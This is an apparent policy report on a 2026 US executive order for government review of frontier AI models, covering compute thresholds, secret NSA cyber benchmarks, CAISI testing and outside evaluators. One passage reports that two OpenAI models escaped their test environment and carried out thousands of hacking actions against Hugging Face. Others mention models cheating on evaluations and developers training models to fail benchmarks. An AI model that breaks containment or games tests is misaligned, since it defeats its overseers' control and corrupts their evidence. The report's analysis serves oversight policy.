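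Free-market critics doubted that the government could review models as quickly as developers released them. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if every model went through a 90-day review, officials would be examining about six at any time. A 30-day review would reduce that to about two, but each team would have a third of the time. Frazier and Rozenshtein conceded another of these critics' objections, that officials who help choose trusted partners can favour some companies over others. Wiles had said the administration did not do this.

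Part of Trump's own movement wanted much more than the draft offered. On 18 May more than 60 of his allies, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, sent him a letter asking for mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. The conservative group Humans First organised the letter, which is quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and compares such models to nuclear systems and aviation. In a poll of Republican voters that the Future of Life Institute released on 22 May, 79% wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to have the power to block dangerous ones. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and question wording affects poll results, but wording alone is unlikely to explain majorities that large.

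Supporters of a mandate got nothing that binds a developer. Görgen found it striking that the draft's one firm enforcement instruction concerned people who use AI to break into computers, while the companies that build the models could decline to take part. However, Section 4 tells the Attorney General to give priority to existing laws and does not create a new crime.

Other critics supported testing but distrusted the arrangements. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman in early May that the administration might use evaluations as a political tool. On the day of the signing, Ball, who had favoured a short review, objected to the classified threshold. He argued that most researchers would not know whether the model they were training had crossed it, and that laboratory employees and the public "have a right to know how this works".

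### What changed in the text

Several reports described the signed order as softer than the cancelled version. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) said the cancelled version had "stricter requirements", and Politico, quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), called the change the industry's "latest victory" against federal oversight. But the full draft in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* differs from the Federal Register text in only two places that affect what agencies or companies do. The signed order shortens the access period from 90 days to 30, and it has agencies consult the Secretary of Commerce "through" the director of NIST, where the draft had them consult the director.

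The remaining edits are minor, such as changing "U.S. Government" to "Federal Government" and correcting a paragraph number. The Washington Times (2026) described a provision on hiring cybersecurity specialists as new, but it was already in section 2(f) of the draft. In *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, Pompilio (2026) correctly calls the two texts nearly identical.

Even the shorter period makes less difference than it appears to, because under the May draft a company could already have offered two weeks, or nothing. The cut lowered the number that officials could cite when asking for more time. Sacks wrote of laboratories being able to "comply" with the voluntary framework, a word that usually implies an obligation, so he presumably expected companies to feel some pressure.

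The table sets out the main disputed or vague points in section 3 and what is known about their origin.

| Point | May draft | Signed order | Reported origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of government access | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days | Industry sought 14 days, according to three unnamed people; Trump accepted 30 after the 1 June meeting |
| Licensing | Section gives no authority for it | Same | Sacks and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for the clause, according to one unnamed source |
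| Models covered | Only "covered frontier models" | Same | Sacks secured a limit to advanced models, according to one unnamed source |
| Who sets the threshold | NSA director | Same | Intelligence agencies and Commerce competed over testing; some in industry wanted the intelligence agencies to lead, according to one unnamed person |
| Treasury's leading role | Named first among three departments | Same | Analysts infer Bessent's influence |
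| Commerce's role | Consulted through NIST's director | Secretary consulted through NIST's director | No reported explanation |
| Who counts as a trusted partner | Not defined | Not defined | No reported negotiation |
| Consequence of a bad result | None | None | No reported negotiation |
| Publication of the framework | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No reported negotiation |

Axios's source credited Sacks with winning the voluntary framework, the limit to advanced models and the shorter period of 30 days. The draft he helped to stop already contained the first two, so only the 30-day period can have come from the bargaining after 21 May. Sacks may have won the other two earlier in May and then objected to the order anyway, or the source may have given him too much credit.

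The evidence that the division of work among agencies was a bargain is circumstantial. Duncan and Zakrzewski read the long list of departments as a result of competing interests inside the administration, which fits the reported rivalry between Commerce and the intelligence agencies over testing. Their reading would also explain why the order gives the NSA's director responsibility for the threshold but does not name the agency that will test each model. No one involved has said so publicly. The addition of the Secretary of Commerce could be a small concession to that department, or just a correction to respect the chain of command, since NIST's director already reports to the secretary.

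Treasury probably owes its leadership of the clearinghouse more to Bessent than to an exchange between departments. An industry source told Axios that it was unclear what expertise Treasury had in finding software flaws, work that CISA and NIST normally lead. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* attributes the department's role to concern for the financial sector and to Bessent's dealings with developers. CSIS also notes that the order gives Wiles a specific role. Agencies must consult the White House chief of staff "through" the National Cyber Director. Section 3 therefore includes the offices of two of the three people who revived the order, and it lists Bessent's department first.

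None of the reported disputes concerned the two gaps that matter most for carrying out the order: the definition of a trusted partner and what should follow a bad test result. The twelve days of renewed negotiation left both as they were. The drafters may have considered these details and left them to the agencies, or may never have discussed them. The agencies later narrowed one of the terms the order had left open. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reports that the unpublished framework excludes open models, which anyone can download. Neither the May draft nor the signed order contains that exclusion.

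## How a model comes to be covered

Outsiders know little about which models the 2026 framework covers, except that it excludes open models. Officials can decide which models to cover by measuring the computing power used to train them, as Biden's order did, or by testing what they can do, as Trump's order requires. A developer can work out the computing power before training starts, but testing capability requires a working model, a set of tasks and decisions about how to run them, and the American benchmark is secret.

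### Counting computing power

Biden's order set a provisional reporting threshold of 10²⁶ training operations (Federal Register, 2023). An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialised model can become dangerous in biology at a much smaller size. The Commerce Department was to replace both figures with its own conditions and update those regularly.

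Nobody has to count operations one by one, because a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads in training. The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The model first multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. The training software then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

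Take a model with 10¹² parameters (a trillion) and a developer who trains it on 2 × 10¹³ tokens:

C ≈ 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶

This is over the threshold, so the developer has to report. With 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens, the result is 9 × 10²⁵ and the developer does not have to report, although users might struggle to tell the two models apart. A model of this size reaches the threshold at about 1.67 × 10¹³ tokens, so a company could avoid reporting by stopping training just before that point.

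Some models use only some of their parameters on each token, a common way to save computing. For these models, N should include only the parameters in use. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters on each token, training it on 2 × 10¹³ tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, far below the order's threshold. The order also does not specify whether the computing power used to train a model includes running a second model to produce the training data.

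Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them if the clusters had fast enough internal connections and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days. At 40% of full speed it would need 29 days, so the order covered machines that could train a reportable model in about a month.

The same numbers appear in the order's provision on foreign customers of American cloud services. Until Commerce decided otherwise, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster of this kind counted as potentially useful for malicious hacking. Biden's order thus used computing power as a proxy for hacking ability, which Trump's order tells the NSA to measure directly.

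### Why a computing line ages

Computing power becomes a worse stand-in for ability over time because the amount needed to reach a given ability keeps changing. If researchers find training methods that need half as much computing for the same result, a developer can match the 1.2 × 10²⁶ model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and has nothing to report. After three more halvings, the developer needs only 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

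Distillation has a similar effect. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's skill without repeating its training. Training a model with 10¹¹ parameters on 5 × 10¹² tokens of those outputs takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3% of the reporting threshold. The formula does not count the computation used to train the large model.

A count of training operations also leaves out the computing people use after training. A model often does better if it can reason for longer, or make many attempts and keep the one that works. Anthropic, for example, ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times when it searched OpenBSD for flaws. Two customers with very different budgets can therefore get very different results from the same model.

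A fixed threshold also covers too many models as chips become cheaper, because more companies can afford 10²⁶ operations and officials receive reports on models that are no longer remarkable. Raising the threshold would exempt those models, but it would also exempt more of the efficient ones that may be dangerous. Commerce's duty to update the threshold would have helped, but no single number solves both problems.

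A computing threshold is still useful as a first filter because it identifies a developer worth watching before the model exists. Crossing it is much weaker evidence that the finished model can do harm.

### From a benchmark to a designation

Under Trump's order, the threshold is to depend on "advanced cyber capabilities", but the Federal Register text gives no method for setting it. To turn a benchmark into a yes-or-no designation, somebody has to choose the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts, the scoring method and the cut-off.

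Suppose that testers choose 100 hacking tasks and decide that a model counts as covered if it solves at least 50. This example is invented, since the NSA's real rule is secret. The 100 tasks are only a sample of all the problems that the testers could have set, and a different hundred would give a somewhat different score. For a model that can solve half of all such problems, the standard error is

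√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or five points. Its score would fall between 40 and 60 about 95% of the time, so luck alone would decide its status.

Models a little further from the cut-off can also be misclassified. One that can really solve 45% of such problems would score 50 or more about 18% of the time, and one that can solve 55% would score below 50 about 13% of the time. To halve the error, testers need four times as many tasks, and each realistic hacking task takes skilled work to build and check.

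Officials could allow for this by setting the cut-off lower, at 40 for instance. They would then cover more models that do not belong in the category, but a participating developer of such a model would only have to give the government up to 30 days of access and complete some paperwork. If officials miss a capable model, its developer may release it before defenders have any warning. A cautious cut-off seems sensible while coverage has such mild formal consequences, though it would be harder to defend if coverage became a way to block releases.

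Weak prompting is a more serious problem than sampling error because it always lowers the score. A model that gets one short instruction and no tools may fail at tasks it could complete with a command line, standard hacking software and several tries. The table gives invented scores for one model under four sets of conditions.

| Conditions | Tasks solved out of 100 | Covered at a cut-off of 50? |
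|---|---|---|
| Short prompt, no tools, one attempt | 31 | No |
| Short prompt, no tools, five attempts | 46 | No |
| Command line and hacking tools, one attempt | 48 | No |
| Command line and hacking tools, five attempts | 66 | Yes |

Adding tasks would not correct the low scores, because the testers would still be measuring a badly equipped model. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a public index of models' hacking skills, warns that testing a model in isolation "materially understates the risk". An attacker would use the model with tools and with software that lets it act by itself, so the index measures the whole system. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services and benefits when customers are worried, but its point still holds.

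The number of attempts can matter as much as the tools. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on any one try, it will solve about 20 of the 100 tasks with one attempt at each. With five independent attempts, its chance on each task rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and it passes the cut-off easily. Attackers can often retry too, since they can see whether an exploit has worked, but each failure against a well-defended network may raise an alarm. The right number of attempts therefore depends on the kind of attack officials have in mind.

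The tester also needs a reason to bring out the model's full ability. A developer that would rather not have its model covered has little reason to look for the best prompt. This matters if companies are to assess their own models against the benchmark, as the White House fact sheet suggested.

### What published tests look like

Whether a model is designated can depend heavily on the choice of test, as the UK AI Security Institute's results for Mythos Preview show when the invented 50% cut-off is applied to them. The model scored 73% on expert-level flag tasks, well above the cut-off. On the 32-step network attack, the first version succeeded in three of ten attempts and would have fallen short, while the later version succeeded in six and would have passed.

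With only ten attempts, though, the margin of error is very wide. The 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 60% for the first version and 31% to 83% for the later one. The ranges overlap, and the cut-off lies inside both. A regulator with only this test could not be very confident that the two versions belonged in different categories.

Long attacks also make the score very sensitive to small improvements. A model that gets each of 32 steps right 95% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, completes the whole attack about 19% of the time. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, it completes the attack 52% of the time. A modest upgrade late in training could therefore move a model across the threshold.

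Anthropic's Firefox test gave a clearer result. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and its predecessor produced two, so officials could have separated the models with a cut-off almost anywhere between those figures. However, the test covers a narrow skill, because the models started from known flaws and did not have to find any.

Booz Allen's index covers more of an attack. It divides an intrusion into seven stages, from reconnaissance to control of the target's domain, the system that manages accounts and permissions across a network. The stages between include stealing credentials and moving from one machine to another. Scoring by stage helps to show where a model gets stuck, which a single percentage can't do. Booz Allen reported that a leading model could now carry out every stage against a real network without human help. It then tested newly released models and had to revise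 its rankings in an addendum, so a benchmark also needs regular updates. The order at least provides for this with its instruction to "develop and maintain" the NSA's process.

These public tests come with scores and some description of the conditions, but none has a legal cut-off. The NSA's benchmark is supposed to have one, but outsiders cannot see it or the choices behind it, so they cannot judge whether it is reasonable.

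### Why classify the benchmark?

The order gives no reason for the secrecy, but there are good ones besides the risk that developers would train their models on the answers. A developer that wanted to avoid coverage could train its model to fail the tasks if it could see them. Realistic tasks may also contain software flaws that nobody has fixed, or techniques that the NSA itself uses. A list of what the agency considers dangerous would also help foreign governments understand what American officials know about attacks and which ones worry them.

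These arguments apply most strongly to the tasks themselves. Officials could disclose the number of tasks, the tools and attempts allowed, and the expected margin of error without revealing any answers. They could also publish old tasks after replacing them, or give developers a practice set of similar difficulty. Publishing the exact cut-off would be riskier because a company could aim to score just below it, though this would be difficult to do precisely without having seen the tasks.

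Neil Chilson, a free-market critic who had doubted that officials could keep up with new releases, accepted the distinction. He told The Daily Signal in August that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works." The order allows assessments to be shared with developers and researchers, which leaves room for such a compromise.

The secrecy makes it harder for developers to plan. Soon after the signing, law firms advised them to prepare for a threshold that did not yet exist. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* told companies to begin evaluating whether their models might meet it, and warned that the benchmark could later influence procurement or regulation. Pillsbury recommended keeping records of capability tests and release decisions. Levi and colleagues suggested that developers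 consider leaving up to 30 days in their release schedules for government access.

A company can use public benchmarks to guess whether its model is covered. If it wrongly assumes that the model is covered, it may keep a finished product off the market for a month unnecessarily. A company that launches a model it wrongly assumed was not covered may face officials who think it should have come to them first. It can also ask the government, which has no deadline to reply. Theresa Payton, who was White House chief information officer under George W. Bush, told The Daily Signal that nobody really understood what would put a model in the "penalty box".

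*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its latest class of tools while the administration completed the framework.

### The reported definition

*White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed the definition of a frontier model among the open questions on 29 July, three days before the deadline. Officials gave companies a partial answer at the White House on 4 August. According to Axios, the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Ramkumar's sources described a narrower category: closed American models with state-of-the-art cybersecurity and hacking skills, as measured by performance benchmarks. Both accounts could be accurate if the national security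 risks are the ones the benchmarks measure.

The same sources expected the definition to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose best models are among the most powerful available, but possibly not Meta or SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI business. They also thought companies and the White House might disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means.

The order calls for a threshold, which most readers would take to be a fixed level of ability, but "state-of-the-art" compares a model with its rivals. Suppose the best model in August solves 60 of the 100 invented tasks, and the best in December solves 90. A new model that solves 60 in December is as good at hacking as the August leader was, but it is not state of the art. A relative standard might therefore not cover it, although a fixed cut-off of 50 would.

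The relative standard has some merit, because defenders gain most from early access when a model can do something that no available model can. By December they could use the August model to look for the same flaws. But the standard fits badly with the aim of knowing which models could help an attacker, since the December model may be cheaper or have weaker safeguards. Developers would also find it hard to apply, because they can see their rivals' public test scores but not what those rivals are about to release.

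The public does not know how the NSA's classified threshold fits with this wording. The agency's interest seems to extend beyond any formal category. Its deputy director said in late August that the NSA wanted access to all AI models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. In December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the agency was scrutinising unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei did not name the models or the sources for this, or say whether anyone had formally designated the models as covered. If this account is right, a developer's status under the threshold may be a poor guide to how much attention it gets.

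Small developers know the least about the framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the August meeting included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and that some smaller laboratories were unhappy that they could not see the rules. Stan (2026) added in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Axios's sources thought that many companies with less advanced systems would fall outside the framework. These companies may still hire lawyers or delay products because they cannot confirm that the framework does not cover them.

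### Dangers the benchmark leaves out

Trump's order directs the agencies to measure only cyber capabilities, although Axios's phrase "national security risks" is broad enough to include biology. A model that gives expert help with a pathogen but solves few cyber tasks is therefore not covered. CAISI can still test for biological risks under its agreements with developers, but the results would not trigger coverage.

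Loss of human control is also missing, although it overlaps with hacking. In July, two advanced OpenAI models got out of their sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face later counted 17,600 hacking actions by the two models between 9 and 13 July, according to The Daily Signal. Both models would probably have scored high on a cyber benchmark, but OpenAI could not have predicted the breakout from those scores, because such a benchmark measures what a model can do when a tester sets it a task.

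The timing of the incident is also a problem for the framework. The models did this while OpenAI was still testing them, and officials have reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Late submission lets officials examine nearly the same version that customers will get, but it does not address risks that arise inside the laboratory before then.

The Congressional Research Service describes the narrower scope as part of a shift from AI safety, which includes making models act in line with human values, to AI security. Cyber skills are also easier to score than most other dangers, so it made sense to begin with them. Yet even within cybersecurity, a benchmark can only include problems its designers thought of. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics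 that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. A benchmark made of simulated break-ins might have missed this progress.

### Open-weight models

The open models that the framework leaves out are also called open-weight models because their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights. Users can run these models privately and modify them. According to Axios, the framework also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release.

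This exclusion is the hardest to justify in a scheme concerned with what attackers can do. The developer of a closed model can change its safeguards or switch it off if a problem appears. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer loses control once the weights are public. Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. A bad test result could therefore change what the public receives only before release. Testers would also need to remove an open model's safeguards and give it some extra training on hacking before examining it, because an attacker could do both.

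The case for exempting open models is mostly about competition. Businesses like these models because they can keep their data on their own machines and adapt the software. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and a review that delayed American ones would not delay them. Ramkumar presented the exemption as part of an effort to make AI safe without slowing innovation. Nvidia, a leading American developer of open models, had access to the people deciding. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Bessent, Lutnick and Trump in the week before the framework's preview, though this does not establish that he asked for the exemption.

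Officials were already reconsidering the exclusion of open-weight models by the time companies heard about it. People familiar with the 4 August meeting told The Daily Signal that officials were considering adding these models. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026), relaying a report by WIRED, described a plan to include them once they reached frontier-level capabilities. Since the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot check whether officials made the change.

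Even if they did, it might have little effect. The best open models have usually trailed the best closed ones. If "frontier-level" means close to the current leader, an open model could match the hacking skills that alarmed officials in April 2026 and still not count, because closed models had improved further by then. A fixed threshold would cover it. The choice between a fixed and a relative threshold matters more for open models than for closed ones, and it is not clear from reporting so far which applies.

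Neither version would bring in Chinese developers. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two families of Chinese open models. Another source told Axios that the arrangement depends on companies wanting the US government's good opinion, which Chinese laboratories do not need. American testers can download and examine these models without permission, as CAISI has done with several, but only after their public release.

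## Who tests the models

American officials can download a Chinese open model at any time, but they can test an American company's unreleased model only if the company provides it. CAISI has arranged this access through written agreements since August 2024. Trump's June 2026 order did not cancel those agreements, but it put the NSA's director in charge of the threshold for which models are covered and left CAISI's parent agency, NIST, with an advisory role. The NSA and CAISI now both have a claim to much of the same work.

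### How a government evaluation works

No statute requires developers to give CAISI their models, so CAISI needs a developer's agreement before it can evaluate one. It announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* only outlines the terms, which cover testing before and after release, joint research and information sharing. It leaves out details such as how long testers may keep a model and who is liable if it leaks.

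How much the testers can learn depends on the access they get.

| Kind of access | What testers can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary interface | See what a customer could get from the model, and try to defeat its safeguards | Refusals hide what the model is able to do |
| An interface to a version with fewer safeguards | Measure the model's underlying ability | The developer can usually still read the testers' prompts |
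| The weights | Retrain the model, study its internal workings, and run it on machines with no outside connection | The government needs powerful computers and has to protect the copy from theft |

NIST reports in its announcement that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed. These versions are more informative for national security tests, because a refusal shows only that the safeguards worked on that occasion, and a determined attacker will keep trying to get around them. If testers also have the ordinary version, they can find out how hard its safeguards are to bypass. The announcement does not mention model weights.

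A company can normally read whatever testers send to its servers, so testers cannot use those servers for tasks based on classified intelligence. For such tasks, the model has to run either inside a government facility or on company servers that the government trusts with secrets. The 2026 agreements allow testing in classified environments, but NIST has not specified which arrangement it uses.

The testers then connect the model to tools, decide how many attempts it gets, and run the tasks. Afterwards they have to read the records of what it did, because a model can reach the right answer by cheating, for instance by finding a published solution online. CAISI has written a research post on the problem, which appears on its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. (CAISSI is the centre's newest name. It follows an order, described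 in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch.)

A hacking task has a clear pass or fail, but no responsible tester would let a model help someone make a pathogen to see whether it worked. For dangers like this, testers can measure "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Suppose 50 volunteers try a harmless laboratory task with a model's help, and 50 others try it with only a search engine. If 20 of those with the model succeed and 10 of those without it, the uplift is 40% − 20%, or 20 percentage points. The standard error is

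√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 50) ≈ 0.09

or nine points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 points to 38. An uplift of 2 points would be reassuring and one of 38 alarming, so a study with a hundred volunteers might settle very little. CAISI is still working out how to do such studies well. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a first draft of its guidance until 22 February 2027.

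Experts from other agencies may join an evaluation. They also give CAISI regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements provide for sharing information with the developer, which then decides how to respond. It can strengthen the safeguards, restrict who gets the model, postpone the release or go ahead unchanged. NIST describes the resulting product improvements as "voluntary". If the developer changes the model, officials have not examined the new version, so the agreements' provision for testing after release is useful.

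### More than 40 evaluations

NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on state-of-the-art models that developers had not released. The total includes unpublished evaluations. NIST's list of CAISI's news and publications contains only about half a dozen assessments of particular models.

The figure is vague even as a count of evaluations. In the preceding sentence, NIST mentions testing before release, testing after release and "other research", so "such evaluations" could include tests of models already on sale. NIST did not give a breakdown or explain whether testing one model for hacking and for biology counts as one evaluation or two. If all the evaluations took place after the first agreements, CAISI completed about two a month. That would be a respectable pace for a small office if they were thorough, but outsiders cannot judge whether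 they were.

The published assessments are also a poor sample of this work, because most concern Chinese models that CAISI could download without anyone's agreement. The exceptions date from late 2024, when CAISI, then under its earlier name, and its British counterpart published joint pre-deployment tests of two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models.

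The centre has been more open about its methods. Besides the draft on uplift, NIST's list includes a paper on the statistics of evaluating language models, another on monitoring AI systems after release, and advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing. Developers can use these to improve their tests, but a hospital or bank can't learn from them whether a particular model is dangerous.

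### What the NSA can do that CAISI cannot

The NSA's staff break into foreign networks and help protect the government's most sensitive ones. They know which techniques work against well-defended targets, and they can build test tasks from software flaws that nobody else has found. They can also compare a model with what foreign intelligence services already do. A model's high score matters less if every hostile government already has the same skills. CAISI's official task is to lead *unclassified* evaluations, so it would struggle to make that comparison by itself.

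However, CAISI's mandate includes biosecurity and chemical weapons as well as cybersecurity, while the NSA's benchmark measures only cybersecurity. CAISI can also publish a method so that outside researchers can find mistakes in it, as it is doing with the uplift draft. If the NSA's benchmark contains a badly designed task, only people with security clearances can notice it.

The NSA also exploits previously unknown flaws for espionage, so it might see a dangerous model that finds them partly as an asset. There is no public evidence that this has affected a decision, but a civilian tester would not have the same incentive.

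Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects to placing such judgments inside an intelligence agency. When the government reviews drugs, vehicles or environmental permits, it uses some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts, journalists or independent experts can later examine. The comparison is fair as far as the criteria go, but publishing a hacking benchmark, unlike publishing a crash test, could help attackers.

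Before a model's release, when a warning would do the most good, the NSA generally needs the developer to supply the model for testing. Once the model is on sale, the agency can use it like any other customer, so the developer cannot refuse. Breaking Defense (2026) argued more broadly that developers cannot refuse testing, because the order makes access voluntary but tells the agencies to assess models regardless. Christopher Koopman, who heads the free-market Abundance Institute, wrote that being labelled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all." The NSA may also assess a model without telling its developer the result, since the order requires sharing only "as appropriate".

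The order does not name the body that should run the tests, and officials disagreed from the start about how to divide the work. Some thought the order gave a new group a job CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Their view has some support, since NIST had announced three new testing agreements four weeks before Trump signed. In practice, CAISI stayed involved. The Journal expected it to keep evaluating models internally, and by October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described it as having a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment. NIST still calls it industry's "primary point of contact" within the government.

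CAISI's agreements allow for classified testing too, so the work is not neatly split into secret tests for the NSA and open ones for CAISI. It would make sense for CAISI to deal with the companies and test for a wide range of dangers while the NSA supplies the secret cyber tasks. The two agencies may already work this way, but no public document confirms it.

### Money and staff

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, puts this at about one-eighth of the annual budget of CAISI's British counterpart, which would make the British figure around $80 million. If each CAISI employee cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. There is no comparable figure for the NSA's testers, because the agency's budget is secret.

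The order adds no money for either agency. Its only hiring instruction is to expand the cybersecurity routes into the US Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme launched in December 2025. The programme had recruited ten employees by the time of the order, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Even if it grows quickly, few of the cybersecurity specialists it recruits may end up testing AI models, because it recruits them for the government in general.

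Some members of Congress think CAISI needs much more money. A bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment that would have lifted a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The bill would only permit the spending, so Congress would still have to approve the money separately.

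### Who runs CAISI

CAISI got a new director in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but he left within days. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over and resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official said the appointment was temporary from the outset. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, also became acting director of CAISI, and Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks. ABC News reported on 8 November that the post was still vacant. CAISI therefore had no director of its own when the agencies finished the framework, or for at least three months afterwards.

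White House officials were meanwhile gaining influence over the centre. According to a Reuters summary of a report in The Information, a senior Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two of them in about April to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with Commerce.

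ABC News reports that critics worry the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being close to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The move could also make up for part of what Commerce lost in the June order. The agencies have to consult Commerce, through NIST, as they develop the benchmark and the threshold, but the order leaves Commerce off the list of officials whom the NSA's director must consult in making the final determination. That list includes the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. If CAISI's senior staff work for those two officials, its evidence may reach the NSA more easily than it would through NIST. But the same two offices would then advise on the threshold and oversee the civilian testers who might have disagreed with it.

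### Testers outside the US government

The UK AI Security Institute has more money than CAISI and publishes scores for American models, including Mythos Preview. NIST lists no comparable CAISI report on an American model since CAISI got its current name in 2025, so Americans have learned more about Mythos Preview's hacking abilities from the British government than from their own. The two bodies cooperate, as they did on Kimi K3. White House officials can tell CAISI to stop publishing, but they have no authority over the British institute. The institute does depend on developers for early access, though, and an American developer under pressure from Washington might withhold it.

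In the autumn, two laboratories also gave access to private evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

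OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR again, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request, though not impose, a delay in publication. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to agree.

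On paper, these private evaluators have firmer rights to publish than CAISI does. They may also see more, because evaluators inside a laboratory can follow a model through training, while government testers usually receive it near the end. The private evaluators would therefore have a better chance of noticing problems like the July breakout from OpenAI's test environment, which happened before release.

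METR has less authority over Anthropic than the comparison with bank examiners suggests. A bank must accept examiners, and the regulator they work for can order it to change its conduct. METR has no such power, and Anthropic let it in voluntarily. Private evaluators also lack the NSA's knowledge of secret attack techniques. Because METR works at both companies, a blind spot in its methods could affect two of the leading laboratories.

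### A proposal for outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' policy paper *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, proposes adding outside experts to the government's own process. Liu mainly objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right technical skills is in a position to catch an error. IAPS reads the order the same way, although the order's text leaves some doubt about who designates each model.

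The paper proposes using federally funded research and development centres, which are independent organisations that work for the government under long-term contracts. It suggests four candidates: a security centre run by MITRE, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The Defense Department would appoint qualified centres as third-party assessors, but federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The government already uses outside assessors to check cloud computing services before agencies authorise their use.

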